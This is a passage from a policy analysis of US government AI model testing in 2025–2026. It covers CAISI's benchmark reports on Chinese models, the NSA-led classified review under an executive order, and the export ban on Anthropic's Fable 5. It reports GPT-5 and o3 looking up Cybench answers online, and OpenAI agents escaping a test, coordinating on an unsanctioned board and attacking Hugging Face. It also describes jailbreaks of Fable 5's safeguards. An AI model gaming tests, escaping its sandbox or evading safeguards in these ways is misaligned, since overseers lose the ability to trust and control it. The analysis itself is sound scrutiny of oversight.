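In December 2025 CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI found that it was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but behind the leading American models. On Cybench, the set of 40 hacking challenges that the institutes had used in 2024, Kimi scored 40%, the same as DeepSeek V3.1. OpenAI's gpt-oss scored 49.5% and GPT-5 73.5%. The gap largely disappeared in mathematics, where Kimi beat GPT-5 on one of the two tests, by 93.1% to 91.8%.

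CAISI also asked Kimi politically sensitive questions in four languages. Kimi's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

The report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, explains its method more fully. CAISI (2026) tested the model on nine benchmarks in five subjects. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved, followed by a combined score.

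| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimated) |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science problems (FrontierScience) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
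| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79 | 63 | No result | 46 |
| Mathematics (range over three tests) | 96–100 | 92–95 | 90–93 | 96–97 |
| Combined score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

The combined score comes from item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who sit different papers. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

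pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models, then puts them on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro:

10^(460/400) ≈ 14

GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 14 times out of 15 on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time. V4 Pro's overall ability was close to that of GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier, so CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind.

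That figure depends heavily on the choice of tests. V4 Pro nearly matched the American models in science, mathematics and fixing software, but it fell far behind GPT-5.5 on PortBench and the tests of hacking and abstract reasoning. Those three tests make up about half the total weight of the nine, because CAISI weights the five subjects equally, hacking and abstract reasoning had only one test each, and PortBench counts for half of software engineering.

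CAISI had a good reason to include PortBench and a non-public version of ARC-AGI-2, since models are less likely to have learned the answers to private tests in training. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. But outsiders have to take its word for that, and they cannot rerun PortBench to check whether the test favors American models.

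The hacking test is public, so other laboratories can repeat it. However, CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the test's 285 challenges and estimated the full score statistically. This score is the least direct measurement in the table, although hacking is the subject there most clearly relevant to national security.

CAISI contrasted its result with DeepSeek's own data, which made V4 Pro look about as capable as American models released two months earlier. But DeepSeek conceded in its technical paper that the model trailed the frontier by about three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, which also mentions estimates that China was about seven months behind. CAISI and DeepSeek therefore probably disagreed by two to five months, rather than the six implied by CAISI's comparison.

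CAISI's cost comparison favoured DeepSeek's V4 Pro over GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model close enough in price and ability to compare. It measured the total cost of tasks that both models solved, because a model with a low price per word can still be expensive if it uses more words. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Seven months earlier, CAISI had reported that DeepSeek's models cost more than a comparable American one. Its prominent publication of the new result suggests that it was not bending its numbers to please the commerce secretary.

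### Three more Chinese models

CAISI published three further evaluations between July and September 2026. The first covered GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. This time CAISI compared the model's security with that of other Chinese open models, and reported that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI also used a prompt that Z.ai recommended for mathematics, and the scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

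GLM-5.2 was much weaker at hacking. It scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, Carnegie Mellon's public hacking benchmark, compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Two weeks later, the joint British and American report on Kimi K3 put GLM-5.2's score on the same benchmark at 24%. The difference is nearly three times the standard error, so the testers probably ran the benchmark differently. A gap of two or three points between models in different reports is therefore weak evidence that one is better at hacking.

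The two institutes also ran Kimi K3 through a more realistic test, an existing simulation of a company network with about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. NIST warned that the network had no defenders and that its designers had deliberately left a route through it, so the result applies to small, poorly defended systems.

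CAISI's report on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, followed on 17 September, according to Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

### More than 40 evaluations, five reports

When CAISI announced its new agreements in May 2026, it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. By then it and its predecessor had published five formal evaluation reports.

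| Period | Reports on Chinese models | Reports on American models |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 (as US AISI) | 0 | 2 |
| September 2025–May 2026 | 3 | 0 |
| July–September 2026 | 3 | 0 |

Five out of 40 is one in eight, but the true published share is uncertain. CAISI may have counted the three models in the first DeepSeek report separately. The figure of 40 may also include only tests under agreements with companies, in which case the Chinese models should be excluded and the published share falls to two in 40. NIST's list of the office's news omits the Kimi K2 Thinking report, so it may omit others.

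CAISI published some criticism of American models. In a post about cheating on tests, it reported that GPT-5 had looked up answers to Cybench challenges online three times and OpenAI's o3 once. It identified no such cases among the Chinese models it checked. American models' scores also appear throughout the reports on Chinese models, but no formal report since 2024 has had an American model as its main subject.

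CAISI's mandate explains much of this. The AI Action Plan directed it to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and to collaborate with American developers and help protect them from security risks. This accounts for the reports on China, but the plan did not forbid reports on American models.

Company confidentiality explains some of the silence. A developer would be unlikely to share an unreleased model if CAISI might reveal its abilities to competitors, whereas CAISI needs no permission to test weights that anyone can download. Confidentiality is a weaker reason for silence once a model is public. The 2024 reports covered models from OpenAI and Anthropic, under voluntary agreements with both. UK AISI published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities in April 2026, and in July CAISI published that model's scores to compare with those of GLM-5.2. Only someone who has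 read the renegotiated agreements would know whether they restrict publication more than the old ones did.

Politics mainly affected the choice of subject. An order to publish the weaknesses of one country's models is political, even if the tests are fair. In a letter asking the White House to let CAISI keep publishing, Budd (2026) praised its public comparisons of Chinese and American models for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". The White House reportedly halted CAISI's publications in June 2026, but the pattern was already more than eight months old by then, so the halt cannot have caused it.

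Most likely, the mandate set the pattern and confidentiality gave CAISI little reason to depart from it. CAISI seems to have reported individual results honestly, including several that were favorable to Chinese models. But readers who wanted to know about American models had to find their scores in reports on Chinese models or wait for the companies to describe the flaws in their own products. When OpenAI disclosed the attack on ChatGPT Agent, CAISI (2025) published a three-paragraph statement that did not describe the flaws and referred readers to the company's blog.

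## June–December 2026: classified benchmarks and the end of public reports

Before June 2026, CAISI was the main office that tested unreleased American models for the government. That month, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a second testing process centred on the NSA. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews.

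### What section 3 requires

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* puts the secretaries of the treasury, defense and homeland security in charge of model testing. The defense secretary acts through the director of the NSA, and the homeland security secretary acts through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The three secretaries must consult the White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director, who runs the president's cybersecurity office; the president's science adviser; and the secretary of commerce, through the director of NIST. The section does not mention CAISI.

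The three secretaries had 60 days to build a classified benchmarking process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The benchmark does not cover biological or chemical weapons, so CAISI had no new rival in those subjects.

The NSA's director decides which models are covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Defense Department. Commerce and NIST are not on this second list, so NIST has a right to be consulted about how the test works but not about which models meet the threshold. The Congressional Research Service's list of tasks leaves NIST out of the benchmark, but the sentence in the order that names NIST applies to both tasks.

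The wording doesn't make clear who judges each model. "Such a determination" comes straight after a clause about determining the threshold, so read literally, it could mean that the director sets the threshold and someone else judges each model. Most readers have assumed that the director does both. The Federation of American Scientists objected in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* that this makes one official both the standard-setter and the verifier, with no outside validation. The objection is fair. The NSA probably knows more about hacking than any other agency, but its knowledge doesn't help an outsider who suspects that the director set the threshold in the wrong place.

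The other task was to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a company can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. The period ends when those partners get the model, although several news reports said it ends at public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before everyone else does.

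Under its final provision, section 3 may not be interpreted to authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This gives companies limited protection, because it restricts only what officials can do under section 3, not their other powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a company could not sue under it if officials started treating the voluntary review as compulsory.

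### The May draft

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May but called it off hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences between that draft and the final order. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and the final order allows up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14. The draft named NIST's director as the person to consult, while the final order names the secretary of commerce, acting through that director.

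NIST was therefore only a consultant in both versions. MediaPost's *White House Postpones AI Exec Order* reported that under the draft, the Treasury, the NSA and the White House's cyber office would have reviewed the models. According to a May edition of Axios' *AI+ Government*, an unnamed industry source asked why the Treasury should have a leading role in finding and fixing security flaws, since CISA and NIST usually do that work. In *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the Washington think tank CSIS also saw signs of a struggle inside the administration over which agencies would lead.

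Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter review a minor win for the industry and otherwise thought the order was "practically the same document". But the difference between 90 days and 30 matters a lot to the testers. Thirty days is enough to run a benchmark, but UK AISI spent months attacking OpenAI's safeguards, waiting for repairs and attacking them again.

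### One model's path to release

Suppose a company wants to give a new closed model, one that it runs on its own servers, to selected banks and hospitals on 1 October and to the public on 15 October. If it follows the order, events might go like this:

| Date | Step | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| August | The company asks the government whether the model is covered | Nothing, unless the company announces it |
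| August | Officials run the classified tests | Nothing; the method and the score are secret |
| August | The NSA's director compares the result with the threshold | Nothing; the order requires no announcement |
| 1 September | The government's 30 days of access begin | Nothing |
| September | Officials tell the company what they found, and it may change or delay the model | Nothing, unless the company describes it |
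| September | The company and the government choose trusted partners | Nothing, unless someone announces the names |
| 1 October | The partners receive the model | Perhaps an announcement |
| 15 October | The company releases the model to everyone | The model, and whatever the company publishes about it |

Someone who uses the model on 15 October can't tell whether the government tested it, whether it met the threshold, or whether the company changed it as a result.

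The secrecy matters most when a model scores close to the threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that the benchmark has 200 tasks, the threshold is 50%, and the model solves 94 tasks, or 47%. The standard error is:

√(0.47 × 0.53 / 200) ≈ 0.035

The model is 3 percentage points below the threshold, and the standard error is 3.5 points, so a different set of equally hard tasks could easily have put it above. Better software tools or more attempts at each task might raise its score to 55%, in which case the outcome depends on how the testers ran the benchmark. CAISI's own reports show that this can matter, since two of them gave GLM-5.2 different scores on the same public test. Readers could notice that discrepancy because both scores were public, but only people with a clearance and a need to know could notice one on a classified benchmark.

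### The instruction to stop publishing

The first sign of trouble for CAISI came in May, when it announced new testing agreements with companies and was soon told to take the announcement down while the White House worked on the order. This account comes from a June edition of Axios' *AI+ Government*, which relied on one unnamed person.

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, again from unnamed sources, that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had directed CAISI to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo, the Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and for Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. The Journal expected CAISI to keep testing models and sharing results within the government. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, and said only that many agencies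 were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

These reports suggest that a White House office took work from a rival in the Commerce Department. In October, however, a senior Commerce official told The Information that six months earlier Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to manage CAISI jointly, according to Reuters. If so, Cairncross may already have been one of CAISI's managers when he told it to stop publishing. But the official had some reason to present the arrangement as Lutnick's idea, and Reuters could not immediately reach either department for comment.

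Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected by letter on 26 June. He addressed it to Cairncross and Kratsios and only copied Lutnick, which suggests he thought the White House controlled what CAISI could publish. He called the NSA's expertise "critical" and did not oppose its new role. He wanted the two agencies to work together, and asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". By August, members of Congress were asking about the missing reports, according to ABC News.

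The halt was not complete, since CAISI published evaluations of three Chinese models between July and September, one of them jointly with UK AISI. These reports are consistent with a narrower instruction that covered only American models or only unreleased ones. But CAISI had not published a formal report on an American model since 2024, so a narrow instruction would mainly have prevented reports that it might never have written. Alternatively, the White House may have ordered a general halt and then made exceptions for Chinese models. The public evidence doesn't settle which happened, partly because nobody has released the instruction.

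Other civilian work continued, including the DualChem chemistry benchmark and the November draft guidance on measuring how much a model helps its users. These are useful to other testers but don't replace a government report on a particular American model.

### The August framework

An unnamed White House official told reporters that the administration had finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). On 4 August, officials went through it with a group of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. They told the companies they would not release the framework to the public but would hold a public event to promote it later that month (Semafor, *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*).

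Most public knowledge of the contents comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about such meetings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that a covered frontier model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that "state-of-the-art" had no clear definition. The lack of a definition is odd because the order called for a threshold that officials could measure. The classified benchmark may supply one, but a company without access to it would have to ask the government whether its model qualified.

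According to press reports collected in Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), the government would hold the model in a high-security environment for the 30 days, log all access and restrict it for the company's own employees. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review. These rules would make it harder for a spy or a disgruntled employee to steal the model. They might also make the testing worse, because much of what CAISI and UK AISI achieved with OpenAI and Anthropic came from working alongside the developers' engineers, who explained their systems and repaired flaws between attacks.

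The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI for a lobbying firm, said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3, according to an August edition of Axios' *AI+ Government*. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials told companies they were thinking of adding open models. Unless they do, the arrangement suits American companies, because CAISI publishes the weaknesses of open Chinese models while a group of agencies reviews closed American models in private.

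Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be. A small developer would struggle to volunteer for a review without knowing the terms. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the result a "de facto licensing regime". Nothing published in August showed that the government had refused anyone permission to release a model under the framework, but a company could reasonably fear losing government business or early access if it declined a voluntary review.

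The NSA's deputy director said on 27 August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models. DiMolfetta reported that the deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. The agency's wish for access to every model gives some support to the criticism of the director's double role, because it gives the NSA a reason to set a low threshold, which would make more models "covered" and bring them in for review. A low threshold may also be safer, but outsiders can't judge whether the NSA picked it for safety or for access.

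### The records lawsuit

On 7 August the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, asked for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind it. It sent the request to the White House's cyber and science offices, the Treasury, and the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports. The cyber office replied that it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources". By 1 September none of the four had produced a record, and the nonprofit sued.

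The request deliberately left out the classified benchmark and thresholds. The framework did not appear to be classified, and a White House official had practically conceded this, telling Axios that its unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Unclassified records can still be exempt from disclosure, for example if they contain trade secrets. But officials had already shown the framework to several competing companies, so it is hard to see how its general rules could be a trade secret.

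Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) contrasts the government's silence with what happened after OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test that July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the failure. The same day METR and Redwood Research, independent research groups that OpenAI had invited in, published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

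The comparison is inexact because people already knew about the break-in, which put pressure on OpenAI to explain it, while nobody outside the government knows what the NSA's tests have found. But within about six weeks of the break-in, OpenAI and the two groups described in detail how AI agents had carried out a real attack. As far as anyone has reported, the framework contains only procedures and definitions.

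The nonprofit had also asked for an injunction to get the records by 30 September. It argued that companies release new frontier models every few weeks or months, so an answer that took a year would describe rules the government had already applied many times. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the cyber office later sent a letter refusing to produce key documents, The Information reported.

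### A new name and new managers

By October CAISI had become CAISSI, its third name in less than three years. The new name includes "Super Intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI, which he also used for his new Super Intelligence Force. The office leads only on unclassified evaluations, and the executive order gives the classified benchmark to others. This division resembles the one between NIST and the NSA in the Computer Security Act of 1987. Congress set the 1987 division in a public law, but the president set the 2026 one by executive order and can change it by signing another.

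The office was in a weak position to defend its responsibilities. In April it got a new director, who lost the job within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also been acting director of CAISSI. The $10 million budget is small even for an office that only runs tests. If each specialist costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, a rough assumption, the budget would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing power.

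Two separate reports suggest that the White House was taking closer control. A White House official described the October plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, and in November two former government officials described the request that staff report there informally. All three sources were anonymous, but the White House official favoured the change, the former officials were in a position to know about it, and their accounts were compatible, so some shift in control probably took place. Neither report confirms that the three officials had moved.

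A closer relationship could help the office if it brought money or made agencies cooperate. But in September the president had asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance. CAISSI is the obvious civilian office to do that. If it found that a company had broken its promises, it would have to ask the people who negotiated the pact for permission to tell the public.

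### The encryption discoveries

The government's secret dealings with AI companies became partly public on 5 December, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said the discoveries did not affect the new post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat.

The next day, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) described months of private talks behind the announcement. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISSI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics. The companies had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and VandeHei could not establish whether they all did. Some intelligence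 officials feared that China would steal the research.

VandeHei also claimed more broadly that the NSA occasionally slows the release of models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several". He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime". He did not identify the models or name any sources, so his claim is much weaker evidence than the companies' own statement about encryption.

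Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA denied on 8 December that it was slowing AI. But DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their work on cryptography. The denial and VandeHei's report of a pause can both be true, since the NSA could have asked for a halt to one dangerous line of research without slowing AI in general. VandeHei's claim about rejected models is harder to reconcile with the denial.

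The bar on mandatory licensing would not necessarily have stopped officials from turning models down. They could have made a request that a company felt unable to refuse, and the process would still have been formally voluntary because the company agreed. Checking whether this happened would require at least the names of the models and some record of what officials asked for.

The episode also suggests that the companies still thought CAISSI was worth informing, and CAISSI had apparently kept some access to sensitive findings after it stopped publishing most of its own.

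### Does publishing results help attackers?

The administration has said little in public to justify the secrecy, but there is a serious case for some of it. If testers find that a new model can break into a common type of hospital equipment through a previously unknown flaw, publishing the result before hospitals fix it would tell criminals which model to use and what to attack. The tests themselves may also need to stay secret, because a good question might be based on an unfixed flaw that the NSA has discovered, and a developer could adjust its model to score just below a published threshold.

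Selective publication can itself reveal dangerous results. If the government published reports on nine models but not the tenth, readers would guess that the tenth was dangerous. Officials could therefore argue that they have to withhold harmless results to keep the dangerous ones secret.

The encryption discoveries are the best example of information worth withholding, because the mathematics could help an attacker. Even so, the companies disclosed that the weaknesses existed and which standards were safe, and the NSA told organisations how to respond, all without publishing a method of attack.

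Most of what CAISI used to publish carries far less risk. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it on ExploitBench, so a capable attacker could find out its score alone. The flaws in ChatGPT Agent were dangerous until OpenAI fixed them, which took one business day. A full account after that would mainly have helped other developers avoid the same mistake. Publishing a finding that a model is easily hijacked gives attackers a hint, but businesses also learn not to connect that model to their email.

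The government's conduct also weakens the argument. The Journal linked the publication halt to growing concern about powerful models, including Anthropic's Mythos. But UK AISI had already published an evaluation of Mythos Preview's hacking abilities in April. In July, a month after the reported halt, CAISI itself published the model's ExploitBench score, which was far higher than GLM-5.2's. If officials believed that such figures endangered the public, they should have withheld the Mythos score first.

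The argument about selective silence is stronger. It justifies treating every covered model alike, perhaps by delaying all the reports, but not hiding the rules. An attacker would learn nothing about how to break into a network from the framework's definition of a covered model, the list of agencies that take part in a review, or a company's right to contest the result. The same is true of simple totals, such as how many models companies have submitted, how many met the threshold and how many changed before release. As of early December, the government had apparently published none of them.

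## 2026: whether AI companies trust government testers

An AI company that gives the government an unreleased model is dealing with a state that tests models, uses them as a customer and enforces restrictions on them. CAISI only tests models, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs export controls. It also works with the Defense Department and the NSA, which use AI for military and intelligence work.

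A company can gain a lot from the evaluator, which may find flaws the company missed and draw on secret knowledge it lacks. The main risk is that what the testers learn will reach officials who want something else from the company.

The public terms of CAISI's agreements don't rule this out. NIST lists "a clear understanding in government of AI capabilities" among their purposes, and other agencies' evaluators may take part in the tests. Information could therefore pass in at least two directions:

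- **To a customer.** A Pentagon specialist who watches a model run without safeguards learns what it could do for the military. That would help colleagues who are negotiating with the developer over price or permitted uses.
- **To an enforcer.** A finding that users can get past a model's safeguards could become grounds for restricting it. CAISI and the export control office both answer to the commerce secretary.

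The agreements' unpublished texts may limit such sharing. Sharing can also help a company, since an agency that is impressed by what it learns may become a customer. Anthropic had a serious dispute with a customer and then with an enforcer in 2026, so its experience is the best test of how much these risks matter.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to accept contracts that allowed use "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic refused because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which required the military to stop using Claude and barred defence contractors from using it on government contracts. According to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn,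 2026), Anthropic challenged the label in court.

Other companies had reason to follow the dispute, because the Pentagon wanted the contract terms at issue from all of them. PBS reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said of his rival, "I mostly trust them as a company."

The government was too divided to carry out the ban consistently. In May the White House was working on guidance that would let agencies get around the label and adopt new Anthropic models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). One attraction was Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic had at first given it only to selected organisations. The Next Web's *Anthropic heads to Washington for crisis talks* reported that the NSA was still using Claude in June. White House and intelligence officials were also pushing forward a classified contract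 that would let the NSA use Anthropic's technology to analyse intelligence and detect new vulnerabilities, according to a New York Times article reprinted as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026).

The Defense Department had called Anthropic a security risk while the NSA, one of the department's own agencies, wanted the company's products. Nothing public suggests that CAISI's test results influenced that decision. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for the conditions the company put on its product, and no test result would have changed those conditions.

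### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work.

The government had tested Fable 5 beforehand. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes thousands of hours of attacks on its safeguards by the US government, UK AISI, private groups and the company's own staff. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the Commerce Department's testing found no significant concerns. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that Anthropic maintained it had explicit government approval to release the model. But Executive Order 14409 gave officials no formal power to approve a release, so any approval was at most an informal assurance.

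On release day, Xander Davies, who leads the UK AISI team that attacks models, wrote that his team had found a jailbreak within a few hours that drew malicious answers to single questions. After two more days of testing, it sometimes worked for tasks with several steps, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. This is compatible with Davies's account, because he claimed only progress towards one.

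On 11 June Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, called Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, after Amazon's researchers found a way past the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason not to exaggerate the problem. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

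Early the next afternoon, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence to supply either model to any other country or any foreign national. The restriction covered foreigners living in the US, including those who worked at Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fortune (2026) called this the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

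### The evidence for the order

Lutnick did not explain the security concern in his letter, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. The company obtained a report that it believed was the basis for the order. Amazon's researchers had essentially asked Fable 5 to read some software and fix its flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

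Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but others shared its view. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to it. Several officials told the New York Times that the report was misleading because OpenAI's best model had the same abilities.

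Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) gave a more alarming account, in which Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. That account is hard to reconcile with an exploit that Haiku 4.5 could also write. The other five companies may have found something worse, but nobody has published their results.

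Officials gave other reasons too, and a test of Fable 5's safeguards could not have settled any of them:

- The administration suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the case involved a global telecom company, and that Anthropic had withdrawn its access.
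- An official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported.
- Several officials complained that Anthropic had dismissed their concerns. People close to the company denied that it had refused to fix anything.

Some observers suspected that the order was revenge for the Pentagon dispute. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, responded to it by celebrating that he had thrown the company out of his department. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, said he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". A White House official told Axios that the two disputes were unrelated, and the New York Times reported that NSA officials had no part in the decision. Anthropic was not the only company affected,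 since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also on hold in early July. The security fears were probably genuine, but four months of hostility help explain why officials went from a phone call to a ban in one afternoon.

### CAISI's part in the ban and the return

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control office, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". Asked whether his office had done the analysis, he said assessment was the job of another part of the department and named CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026).

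This does not show that CAISI recommended the ban, and its pre-release tests had reportedly raised no significant concerns. CAISI may have tested the model again after Amazon's warning. A US official said the government ran its own tests once the problem seemed to need attention, but did not make clear whether that was before or after Lutnick's letter. If the tests came before the letter, the testers had less than a day to run them.

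Even so, Kessler's answer would worry a company's lawyers, because he was the official responsible for restricting models and had named the office to which companies voluntarily give their models as the government's source of risk assessments. He had also used a quick procedure, a private "is-informed" letter telling one company that it needs a licence. Such a letter does not need the review by the State, Defense and Energy departments that an ordinary licence application does, and they did not review this one.

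CAISI then helped decide what Anthropic had to fix. The company sent engineers to Washington, hoping to prove it had already solved the problem. CAISI and the NSA judged the changes insufficient, and Anthropic made more, according to the US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless programming requests.

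On 26 June, Commerce let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 still needed approval from the Pentagon and the NSA, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, almost three weeks after it disappeared.

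By then several offices had more than one role in the case:

| Body | Tested the models | Used Anthropic's models | Could restrict them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Yes | Only for testing | No, but it judged the fixes |
| Commerce's export control office | No | No known use | Yes |
| NSA | Yes | Yes | It had to approve Fable 5's return |
| Rest of the Pentagon | Could take part through TRAINS | Banned them in March | It had to approve Fable 5's return |

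The Pentagon's role is the most troubling because it had a say in whether Anthropic's most important product could go back on sale while the company was suing over the supply-chain label. There is no evidence that the Pentagon used this power to gain an advantage in the lawsuit or the contract dispute, but a company in Anthropic's position could hardly ignore the possibility.

CEPA, a think tank, objected that the government had reviewed and cleared Fable 5, then disabled it within 24 hours of a complaint from another company. "Cleared" is too strong, since CAISI had no power to clear anything, but CEPA's objection is otherwise fair. Submitting to the government's tests did not protect Anthropic from other officials, and no published rule specified which jailbreaks would lead to a ban.

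Anthropic began drafting a common standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would score a jailbreak on four measures: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would score low on the first, because weaker models could do the same work, and probably high on the third, because it needed only a simple request. The standard could make the government's decisions more predictable. But the companies writing it would benefit from low scores, and the same dangerous ability would score lower on the first measure as existing tools improve.

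### Cooperation after the ban

The testing agreements with CAISI show little about trust after the ban, because all five companies signed them before it.

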